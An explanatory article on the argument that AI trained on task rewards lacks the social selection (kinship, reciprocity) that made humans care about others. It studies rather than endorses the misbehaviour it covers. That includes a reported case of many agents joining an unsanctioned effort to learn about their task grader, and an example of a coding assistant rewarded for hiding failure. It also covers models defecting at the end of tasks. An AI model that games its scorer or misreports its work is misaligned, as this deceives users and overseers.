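# Missing Social Selection Pressures in Reinforcement Learning on Task Rewards

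## What is the argument from missing social selection?

The argument from missing social selection holds that AI systems trained by rewarding them for completing tasks will probably not come to care about others as most people do. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their makers intend. According to the argument, people care about others because our ancestors lived in groups, where those whom others trusted, helped and chose as partners left more descendants than those whom others avoided or punished. Developers train many of today's AI systems on task rewards, which do not depend on how other such systems treat the one being trained. The best-known proponents are Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

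### Natural selection and innate drives

Natural selection acts on populations over generations. Individuals carry slightly different versions of the same genes, and a version that helps its carriers leave more surviving offspring becomes more common in the next generation. As the frequencies of gene versions change, so does the kind of body and brain that a typical genome builds, even though no individual learns anything in the process.

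A genome is too small to hold instructions for every situation an animal will meet. The human genome has 3 billion DNA bases, or around 750 megabytes, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of an animal's behavior is therefore learned during life, guided by innate drives, which are motivations built in by the genome, such as hunger or distress at a child's crying. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, divides the brain into two subsystems. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns from experience. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies genetically specified rewards, which are positive for eating when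 hungry and negative for pain. He believes some of these rewards lie behind compassion, friendship and the sense of fairness, and also behind spite. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that endorses this picture, says that the learning subsystem could learn almost anything and that the steering subsystem determines what it is trained to learn. Byrnes's division is one theory of the brain among others, but the argument requires only the weaker claim that people are born with some motivations directed at other people.

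Social selection is natural selection in which an individual's reproductive success depends on how others of its kind treat, choose or punish it. A thick coat helps an animal through the winter whatever its neighbours do, but sharing meat helps the animal only if its neighbours respond by sharing in return, siding with it in fights, or preferring it as a mate.

### How developers train AI systems

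Reinforcement learning trains a single learner. In a modern AI system, that learner is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Together, the parameters define a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the method with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds of trial and error it learns to run the heater when the room is cold.

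Each self-contained training attempt is an episode, and only rewards received before the episode ends count for an action. Their sum is the return. In many settings later rewards count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on up to the last step, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm performs a policy update. It works out which small change to each parameter would make the better-rewarded actions more likely, and makes that change. This process involves no population or offspring, since each update modifies the same network.

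Large language models have already been pretrained when this stage starts, so their behaviour is not random. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of mostly human-written text. The resulting model continues documents fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant. Lambert shows this with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated scraps of web text.

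Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model according to whether the finished task passes a check, such as a correct answer or a passed test. The reward depends only on the final result and not on the reasoning that led there, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) explains. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each problem the model produces a group of attempts, and each attempt scores 1 if its answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average:

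advantage = (own reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure one of about −0.6. The update makes everything in the successful attempts more likely and everything in the failed ones less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same weight, so a considerate step and a callous step in a successful attempt are reinforced equally. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no learning signal. The attempts compete in a sense, because each one's score affects the others' advantages, but they don't interact, so none of them can help, shun or punish another.

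Human-feedback training takes its reward from human judgements of outputs. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. An episode here is typically one prompt and one reply.

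In practice, developers combine these methods. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, went through a long outcome-based stage, then imitation of about 800,000 selected samples, then a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert adds that the compute used for post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, has since grown rapidly, with much of the increase going to reinforcement learning. A system trained on task outcomes alone is therefore an idealisation, and the argument applies to real systems to the degree that outcome rewards shape what they end up pursuing.

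### Behaviour, means and ends

People may call a system "cooperative" because of how it behaves or because of why it behaves that way. For example, an AI agent might need a server on which another team's job is still running, and wait for the job to finish. Waiting is observable cooperative behaviour, whatever the reason for it. If the agent waited because killing the job would have tripped an alarm and cost it the task, it cooperated as a means. If it gave weight to the other team's work and would have waited even without an alarm, it showed concern for others as an end. The argument claims that AI systems will lack this kind of concern, which need not involve feeling and requires only that other parties' interests count in the system's choices for their own sake.

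A prosocial disposition is a stable tendency to benefit others or respect their interests, even without reward and when nobody is watching. A single observation cannot distinguish it from good behavior that depends on a reward or an observer. The difference appears when the reward or the observer is gone. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to develop something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules" than pride in following them, and this desire lasts only while someone might notice. Most people, by contrast, follow many norms in private and feel good about it, which he traces to an innate reward that responds to what others would think. The robot is hypothetical, so the example clarifies the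 distinction but does not show how real systems turn out.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's website, that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice. There are many reasons to act nicely, and most of them stop applying when circumstances change. Bad behavior in a test is also weak evidence about what an AI system values, because the system may have misread the task.

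### The argument in steps

The reasoning can take the following form.

1. Human concern for others arose because social selection favoured it.
2. Outcome-based reinforcement learning contains no such pressure.
3. Nothing else in the training of AI systems does the same work.
4. So AI systems trained in this way will lack concern for others as an end.

Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky sets out the argument in exactly these steps, but each step has a basis in their writing. For the first step, Soares wrote in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that humans are kind because "our nice/kind/compassionate ancestors had more kids than their less-kind siblings", presumably because they were better at forming alliances. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also on the book's website, gives a longer version. Early humans had to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them, and the easiest way to model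 another person's mind was to use their own brain as a stand-in. This modeling was not fully separated from their own feelings, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. On this account, friendship is a "distant echo of our need for allies in a tribal setting". A companion page, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, adds that it plausibly mattered that our ancestors had a limited ability to deceive one another and to track exactly who was related to whom.

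Yudkowsky and Soares present all this as informed guesswork. They say that evolutionary biologists are still exploring possible explanations, and they expect that the field has missed at least one vital cause. They use that uncertainty to argue that nobody could recreate human kindness by copying the ancestral environment. But the uncertainty also weakens the first premise, because without a full list of causes, nobody can be sure how much social selection contributed to kindness.

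The second premise follows almost directly from how outcome-based training works. When the reward is 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other, it does not depend on how anyone else treats the system. Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers train current AIs "to solve synthetic challenges and to imitate human-generated text", not to win allies and mates among their own kind. The premise is secure for a model that works alone on problems with an automatic checker, but it becomes less secure as tasks come to involve people or other AI agents.

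The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Without it the conclusion does not follow, because concern that had one cause in humans could have a different cause elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise with an analogy. A robot arm needs neither soft skin nor anything like blood, though someone who knew only biological arms might suppose it did. Biological arms have blood because of which structures evolution could easily build. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that kindness is likewise one solution to a problem that an AI will either not face or solve by other means. The analogy shows that a mind could be capable without being kind, but the proponents need further arguments to show that training on human text and human ratings would fail to make a mind kind.

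*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* examines whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer and lets a reader check it. Rewarding only correct answers did not reliably produce such reasoning, but adding a reward for these properties improved them without reducing accuracy. This fits the second premise, since a quality that developers want but do not reward may fail to appear. It also gives some support to critics of the third, since the quality may appear once developers reward it. These results are only weak evidence about social selection, though, because useful reasoning is far easier to measure than concern for others.

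### The rejoinder Soares was answering

Soares wrote his post in reply to a hopeful view he had met in several forms. He loosely attributed it to the researchers Divia Eden and John Wentworth and to advocates of shard theory, a research programme that explains values as the product of reinforcement during an individual's life. On this view, training may naturally tend towards kindness, especially if it places many agents in social situations or if humans design it to encourage friendliness. A young mind that meets approval for playing nicely and disapproval for crossing others might commonly "internalize into its core goals the notions of kindness and compassion". The supporting evidence was that sociopathy has not spread through the whole human population, apparently because people can detect those who do not really care about them and deal with them less.

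Soares said his summary might be wrong, and it should not be read as any one opponent's own statement. In his answer, he also argued that even with social pressures in place, a different kind of mind would probably satisfy them without becoming kind. The numbered argument is the more modest part of his case, because someone could accept it and still hope that adding social pressure to training would help, though Soares rejects that hope.

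Byrnes makes a related argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). He argues that algorithms that search for whatever actions maximise an objective are ruthless by default, and that humans are mostly not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. An AI built mainly on reinforcement learning would lack such instincts unless its programmers wrote an equivalent into the reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. He exempts systems that get their abilities mainly by imitating people, including today's language models, because the people they imitate are not ruthless by default. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of language-model training, and that a system built on imitation might keep humanlike goals as it grows more capable. Byrnes expects the influence of imitation to fade in any system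 that makes open-ended discoveries. He therefore thinks the argument applies fully to a kind of system that does not yet exist.

### Where critics press

Some critics think that the first premise looks at the wrong process. In a comment on Soares's post, Byrnes pointed out that when shard theorists compare humans with AI systems, they mean what a person learns within a lifetime. They regard evolution as a bad analogy for AI training, and he agreed. If kindness comes from particular reward signals acting on a learning brain, it matters whether an AI has comparable signals, not how humans came by theirs. Another commenter, who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts, agreed with Soares that repeating the ancestral selection pressures would be a doomed plan, but thought it was also unnecessary, because engineers could study the existing mechanisms of human social instincts and build something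 with the same effect. On this view, kindness will not appear unaided, but the missing history is not a serious obstacle.

Another comment proposed "Niceness is contingent" as a better title, on the ground that niceness arises often and reliably in nature. If it does, that would count against the idea that human kindness was a fluke of one lineage. But all of those cases came from natural selection, so they don't show whether niceness would arise under a different process.

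The second premise is open to challenge wherever people or other agents affect which behaviour training strengthens. Human raters prefer some replies to others, customers keep some products and drop others, and developers can train several agents together. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, argues that training a model for a task is less like natural selection than like breeding, where a breeder decides which traits count. If the comparison is right, the absence of natural social pressures matters less than what the breeder selects for and whether the breeder can see it. A breeder who can observe only behaviour may still produce an agent that cooperates as a means to some other end.

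Critics of the third premise can point to deliberate design and to pretraining, which exposes a model to a vast record of people being considerate to one another. Others doubt that reasoning without experiments can settle the matter. Another commenter on Soares's post found the arguments on that question too loose to be worth disputing point by point and asked for experiments on whether agents develop niceness in suitable environments.

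### Likely, not inevitable

The word "will" in the fourth step is stronger than what its proponents mean. Soares said he was not claiming AIs would "definitely not have empathy". *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, describes AI as "unlikely to care about us even a small amount", and Yudkowsky and Soares deny saying that the target "literally can't be hit". They expect that engineers would find the problem more tractable with many decades of work and unlimited retries after failure. Byrnes explores the possibility further in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he takes human social and moral drives as a possible starting point for design. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AI systems probably can too.

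The claim is therefore about what current methods tend to produce when nobody has found a way to build concern in. An AI system whose makers had deliberately given it such concern would not refute the argument. But it would be strong evidence against the argument if systems repeatedly developed this concern without anyone designing it in, and kept it when it lowered their reward and nobody was watching.

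## How did kinship produce care, and are AI systems kin to anyone?

Kinship is the simplest of the pressures that may have made people care about others. A version of a gene can spread by helping its carrier, or by making its carrier help others who have the same version. Relatives are the most likely to have it because they inherited their genes from the same ancestors. Biologists call this kin selection, and it explains why many animals feed young that are too weak to help them in return.

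### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William D. Hamilton worked out when such help pays. As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* presents his rule, natural selection favours a gene for a social behaviour if

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the genetic relatedness between the two. Fitness means roughly the number of surviving offspring. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings, because each parent has two copies of a gene and passes one on at random, so a copy in one sibling has an even chance of being in the other. It is 0.125 for first cousins and about 0 for unrelated members of the same population.

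Suppose an act of help leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the recipient with 3 more. If the recipient is a full sibling, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the help. If the recipient is a first cousin, rb is 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, so selection works against it. Selection would favour helping a cousin only if the cousin gained more than 8 offspring for each one the helper lost. The helper does not need to calculate this, because selection shapes innate drives. An animal drawn to feed its siblings will follow the rule even if it has no concept of a sibling.

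Relatedness is a comparison with the rest of the population. People share nearly all their DNA with any stranger, but that does not make strangers kin in Hamilton's sense. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common definition:

R = (Q − Q̄) ÷ (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene version in question, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. For a random stranger, Q equals Q̄, so R is zero no matter how much DNA the two share.

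Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up, so two helpers achieve twice as much as one. Later biologists extended the rule to other cases by redefining the benefit b and the cost c statistically. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, compared this statistical cost with the cost a hypothetical experiment would measure, and the two differed. The extended rule may therefore describe how a gene spreads without identifying what causes it to spread, but the simple version is enough for the argument about AI.

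### From relatives to neighbours

A genome can build a drive that responds to cues that usually go with kinship, such as having grown up together or being nearby, since it cannot contain a list of an animal's relatives. Biologists call a population viscous if its members stay close to where they were born. Kanwal and Gardner (2022) explain in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* that even indiscriminate help goes largely to kin in such a population, so altruism might evolve even in microorganisms that are unlikely to recognise their relatives.

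Whether selection favours an indiscriminate drive to help depends on the average relatedness of those it benefits. Imagine a camp in which half of a person's neighbours are first cousins and the other half are unrelated. The average relatedness is 0.0625, so selection would not favour help that lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises others' by 3. But a shouted warning about a snake might lower the helper's fitness by 1 and raise others' by 20. Since 0.0625 × 20 is 1.25, which is more than 1, selection would favour warning everyone. On this account, help that takes little from the helper relative to its benefit extends to non-relatives first. If descendants of these people later live among strangers, they still have the drive, and a stranger in danger triggers it just as a cousin would have. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that it mattered how poorly our ancestors could track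 exactly who was related to whom.

### When neighbours compete

But relatives who live close together also compete with one another. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out how much this competition matters. The model divides a population into patches, each with room for N breeding females. The females help one another, have many offspring and die. Each offspring then stays on its home patch with probability s or moves to a distant one, and natives and newcomers compete for the N places on each patch.

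In the simplest version, where reproduction is asexual, the overall effect of an act of help on the helper's genes is

W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R

Here R is the helper's average relatedness to offspring born on her patch, including her own. The first two terms are Hamilton's rule, and the last accounts for crowding. Help adds b − c offspring to the patch, and a share s of them stay and take places from others. A share s of those displaced were also born on the patch, so they are likely to be the helper's relatives.

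With four females per patch, a 90 percent chance of staying, and the same help as before (c = 1 and b = 3), relatedness on the patch is about 0.64. The benefit to relatives is then 1.91, well above the cost of 1. But the extra offspring crowd out relatives, a loss of 1.03. The total is about −0.12, so selection works against the help.

The result does not depend on the 90 percent figure. When Taylor substituted the formula for R, every term involving s cancelled, and the condition became b/N > c. A female's own share of the benefit she provides has to exceed what she gives up to provide it, just as in a freely mixing population. Staying closer to home makes neighbours more closely related, but it also makes them compete more, and the two effects balance exactly. Hamilton had anticipated part of this. In a companion paper, Taylor (1992) quotes him as calling a population without long-range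 migration or room to expand "rather hostile to altruism".

The balance depends on the details of the model, though. Taylor himself found that altruism can evolve if offspring help one another just before they disperse, since the beneficiaries then take much of the benefit elsewhere. Whitlock (2011) concluded that local competition cancels the benefits of cooperation only under restrictive conditions. Kanwal and Gardner changed one assumption and let individuals leave more readily when their patch is crowded. Selection favoured this habit, and the extra survivors that altruism produced then moved away instead of competing with their relatives. With four breeders to a patch and half of all migrants dying on the way, selection favours help in their model whenever the helper loses less than about 0.43 of the benefit produced. The limit is 0.25 if everyone leaves with the same fixed probability.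 If a helper loses 1 to produce a benefit of 3, the ratio is 0.33, so selection favours the help only under the new assumption. Their simulations of 25 populations, each with 50,000 breeders, also showed more potential for altruism where fewer individuals dispersed.

According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations (1994)*, Hamilton's rule still holds if relatedness is measured relative to the individuals who compete locally, not the whole species. By this measure, a cousin does not count as kin if everyone she might displace is also a cousin.

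### How strong is the evidence for humans?

Kin selection is well supported as a general process. Under Hamilton's rule, helping evolves when its benefit, weighted by relatedness, exceeds its cost. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* measured each term of the rule in wild populations of these small woodland birds, some of which help to raise another pair's brood. Helpers had an average relatedness of 0.16 to the brood, and helping cut their survival rate by 0.23. On the paper's figures, the weighted benefit is roughly 0.05 and the cost about 0.03, so the rule holds. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on robots whose artificial genomes evolved by mutation and selection. The rule predicted the outcome accurately, even though the genes interacted in ways that broke several of Hamilton's assumptions.

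The case that human kindness began this way is much weaker, partly because nobody can measure r, b and c in our ancestors' groups. Kin selection readily explains why people favour their own families, but it explains kindness to strangers only if care for kin spilled over to others. For that to happen, enough neighbours had to be kin, and local competition must not have cancelled the benefit. People also had to be so poor at telling kin from others, or helping had to take so little from the helper, that a more selective drive would not have done better. Each of these conditions is plausible, but the evidence from the tits and the robots does not test any of them. Reciprocity and reputation could also have produced kindness to non-relatives, either alone or by extending drives that first evolved for family. Kinship is therefore a likely origin for some human care, but a much less certain one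 for concern about people in general.

### Why training has no relatives

The rule depends on differences in reproduction, and reinforcement learning has none because it only modifies a single network. Eight attempts by the same model all have the same parameters, so Q and Q̄ are both 1 and the relatedness formula gives zero divided by zero. The attempts differ in behavior, but they have no inherited differences for selection to act on.

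Ordinary training would not teach attempts by the same model to help one another whenever b is greater than c, even though they might seem to be perfect kin, like identical twins. Suppose the attempts could interact, and one gave up 1 point so that another gained 3. If the reward for each attempt is its own score, the helper has done worse. It has also raised the group's average, which lowers its advantage further. The update then makes helping less likely, even though the recipient runs on the same parameters.

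The result changes if developers give all the copies a shared reward. The same act then raises the total by 2 points, and training makes it more likely. There are also cases in between. If a copy's reward is its own score plus some fraction w of the other copy's score, helping pays when

wb > c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with w in place of r. But ancestry determines r, whereas developers choose w and can set it to zero.

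Copies with the same weights, trained on a shared reward, are the nearest thing in AI to a family. The comparison does not require a common ancestor. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that Hamilton's rule, in its most general form, also covers relatedness that does not come from ordinary kinship. For example, a "greenbeard" gene gives its carriers a recognisable mark and makes them help others with that mark.

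The comparison gives no reason to expect care for people, because a person's interests count towards the shared reward only if the developers include them. If they do not, a team of copies loses no reward by ignoring a bystander. Training on human text makes a model resemble people in some ways, but this is not kinship in the sense that matters for Hamilton's rule. Resemblance matters there because helping a similar individual makes the shared trait more common, and helping a person does not spread a model's parameters. Any concern for people that a model learns from human text would need a different explanation.

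A shared reward does not guarantee care, even among copies of the same model. It strengthens whatever behavior raises the team's score, so a model could learn to help other copies only as a means to that score. In humans, evolution instead produced feelings for relatives that persist even when helping them brings no advantage. It is an open question whether training on a shared reward would do the same.

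### Kin selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He focuses on a future population of AI systems more than on updates to a single model. In that population, people, and later the systems themselves, would copy and modify the successful designs and drop the rest. Designs would spread at different rates, so Hamilton's rule would apply more directly. Hendrycks argues that preserving humans would not help AI systems propagate their own information, because we are too different from them. He adds that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not like to be treated the way we treat cows. He expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another and so be biased against people.

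He reverses the rule when he writes that kin selection happens only if the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness. Relatedness must be greater than that ratio (r > c/b). The error does not affect his conclusion about people, because relatedness between a person and an AI system is about zero, so no costly help could meet the correct condition.

Hamilton's rule alone does not support his claim about bias. With r = 0, it predicts that AI systems would be indifferent to people and make no sacrifices for them. Bias against people would also require AI systems to compete with them for something, and hostility to outsiders has causes other than kinship. AI systems would not necessarily favour one another either. If a data centre had room for a fixed number of copies of one model, a copy that helped another would only displace a third, much as in Taylor's patches. Copies would count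 as kin mainly when their competitors were different models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test joined in one unsanctioned effort. Most of them seem to have joined to get information rather than to look after fellow copies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used an AI system to label the motives of 100 of them. Of these, 97 appeared to want information about the program that would score their tasks, while only 21 received a label for helping peers or returning favours. An agent could have several labels, and METR did not check the labels in detail.

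Some of the behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. METR describes a "general inclination" to help peers, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But METR did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training, so it cannot distinguish a drive to help copies from, for example, habits of teamwork learned from human text. The agents were also not all copies of one model. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that a second model accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Better evidence for a kin-like drive would be agents that gave up reward to help copies of themselves but not to help equally useful agents running a different model.

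## Does episodic training meet the conditions for reciprocity?

Kin selection does not easily explain why people help friends and neighbours who are not relatives. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) proposed that an animal can gain by helping an unrelated partner if the partner is likely to return the help later. A hunter with more meat than he can eat loses little by sharing it, and he gains a lot if the recipient shares with him on a day when he comes home with nothing. This kind of exchange between partners who meet repeatedly is called direct reciprocity.

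Some animals do help selectively. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which pairs of flycatchers could join an attack on an owl near another pair. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near a pair that had helped them, 2 stayed at their own nest, and none attacked the owl near a pair that had not helped.

### Trivers's conditions

Reciprocity needs particular circumstances to evolve:

- Partners meet repeatedly, so there are occasions to repay.
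- Each can recognise the other.
- Each remembers how the other behaved.
- An act of help benefits the recipient more than it costs the helper.
- Each can withhold help from a partner who cheats.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism*, reciprocity may evolve without recognition if each individual interacts with only one or a few others during its life.

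If these conditions held among our ancestors, selection could have favoured drives such as warmth towards someone who has helped and anger at someone who has cheated. People feel this warmth and anger even towards strangers they will never meet again, much as care that evolved for kin can extend to non-relatives.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of reciprocity is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each scores R = 3 (the reward). If both defect, each scores P = 1 (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector scores T = 5 (the temptation) and the cooperator scores S = 0 (the sucker's payoff).

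Defecting always scores more than cooperating, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who cares only about the score therefore has no reason to cooperate in a single round, even though two cooperators score more than two defectors.

In the iterated version, the same players meet again after each round with probability w, the continuation probability. The game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a strategy called grim trigger. A player who always cooperates expects

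R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

A player who defects from the start gets T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Permanent defection against it earns the same as against grim trigger, so w must again be at least 1/2. But a player can also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next while tit-for-tat retaliates. This yields T, S, T, S and so on, with an expected total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Cooperating throughout is at least as good when

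w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3

Tit-for-tat needs w to meet both conditions, so its threshold is 2/3. At w = 0.6, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 7.5 points and permanent defection earns 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 7.8. Forgiveness requires a longer expected future because a player who defects can return to cooperation and then defect again.

### Trivers's conditions in training

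A model that trains alone on problems with an automatic checker has no partner. The checker cannot identify the model, store a record of an earlier trick or withhold a score for the next answer.

Episodes with a human or simulated user come closer to meeting the conditions. The user may benefit greatly from an honest answer that takes the model little extra effort. Within one conversation, the model does not need to recognise the user because there is only one, and it can read everything that either party has written. The user can also withhold information or stop cooperating, but this matters for training only if it affects the reward before the episode ends. In human-feedback training, an episode is typically one prompt and one reply, so the user cannot respond to the model's reply before the episode ends.

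The limit follows from the mathematics of the policy update. Let τ be an episode, P(τ) its probability under the current policy, and R(τ) its return. The average return is

J = Σ P(τ)R(τ)

The sum runs over all possible episodes. Writing ∇ for the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, the update follows

∇J = Σ P(τ)R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

P(τ) is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Only the policy's probabilities depend on the parameters. Each action a, taken in situation s, therefore contributes

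G ∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and G is the discounted sum of rewards from that action to the end of the episode. Earlier rewards contribute nothing on average because the action could not affect them. The formula does not include rewards from later episodes.

A coding assistant that fails to finish a job might get a reward of 0 for admitting this and 1 for hiding it. If the user discovers the deception a week later and stops using the assistant, five further sessions that would each have earned 1 never take place. Across all the sessions, honesty would have earned 5 and deception 1. But G for the first session is 1 for deception and 0 for honesty, so the update makes deception more likely. The lost sessions add nothing to the training signal, and developers can replace them with sessions from other users.

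If a deceived user returns distrustful, that distrust is part of the starting situation of a new episode. If it lowers every attempt's score equally, the group's average falls by the same amount and the advantages stay the same. Training on the new episode may teach the model how to handle distrustful users, but it does not make the original deception less likely.

Across episodes, w is effectively zero, below both thresholds. Natural selection is very different because an animal's reproductive success depends on its whole life, so a partner who leaves next week or next year can still lower a cheat's fitness.

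### How much weight learners give the future

Within an episode, the discount factor γ works much like the continuation probability w, since it also reduces the value of later rounds. Together they give the next round a weight of γw. With w = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, that weight is 0.45, so a learner playing against grim trigger would do better to defect, even though the game lasts ten rounds on average.

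In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when self-interested learners sustain cooperation. Their basic game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b, where b is greater than c. Most of their learners used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, usually chooses the action with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random.

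In a one-round game, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each learner's choice is the best reply to the other's. Learners that rarely explored could still settle into frequent cooperation if they began with high enough estimates of its value, but this cooperation disappeared when they explored more. Learners can therefore cooperate during training because they have not discovered that defection earns more reward.

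In the repeated game, by contrast, Geng and colleagues found that grim trigger can be stable if γ > c/b, while win-stay, lose-shift requires γ > c/(b − c). Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, so two players can resume cooperation after both have defected. In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, learners that started out defecting moved to this strategy.

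Tit-for-tat was not a stable result of learning. Against a partner who plays it, each act of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round. If γb is greater than c, the learner does best to always cooperate, even when tit-for-tat would retaliate. If γb is less than c, it does best to always defect. The threshold of 2/3 shows when cooperation is the better response to tit-for-tat, but not that a learner will adopt tit-for-tat itself.

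The conditions also depend on the payoffs. In the general notation, the condition for win-stay, lose-shift is γ > (T − R)/(R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, so no discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition.

The analysis covers small learners that play a continuing game, so its formulas do not transfer directly to language models, but the result about the future probably does because it comes from comparing returns. A developer who wants cooperation could raise γ, but this only gives more weight to later rewards within the episode, so a user who leaves after the episode ends still doesn't affect the return. Even when the condition holds, it makes cooperation stable only as a means to reward.

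### Retaliation inside a long episode

Developers could meet most of Trivers's conditions by training a model on long tasks with a simulated partner. Suppose the model needs the partner's help at several stages, and the partner stops helping if the model lies. A lie at an early stage then lowers the rewards at later stages, and the return G for the lie includes that loss.

A model can still gain by defecting at the end of a task. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, without discounting, cooperating throughout earns 30. Defecting only in the last round earns 27 + 5 = 32, because the partner has no chance to retaliate. Defecting in the last two rounds earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, the same as cooperating throughout. A model that can tell when the task is about to end would therefore learn to cooperate until the last round and then defect. A partner that was also learning might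 respond by defecting earlier. Ending tasks at random would remove the incentive to defect, provided w stayed above the threshold.

Training of this kind could make a model cooperate reliably with partners who can retaliate, but that cooperation might not extend to partners who cannot. Developers would have to test this in a round that the model knows is the last.

### Memory across sessions

A system that stores notes about its users can recognise a returning user and recall an earlier dispute, which meets two of Trivers's conditions. Storing notes does not by itself change the credit for past actions, because the notes are just part of the next episode's starting situation.

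The result would be different if developers treated a month of sessions with the same user as one episode. Later rewards would then count towards earlier actions, and w would be roughly the chance that the user returns. If nine users in ten came back after each session, w would be about 0.9, well above both thresholds. But the training signal would be noisy, because many other things that happen in a month also affect whether a session goes well.

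### Incentives that leak between episodes

Some training set-ups reward long-term effects even when their designers meant to exclude them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2.

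With γ set to 0, each step was in effect its own episode. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic form of the policy update above, almost always learned to defect, as expected from the credit-assignment argument.

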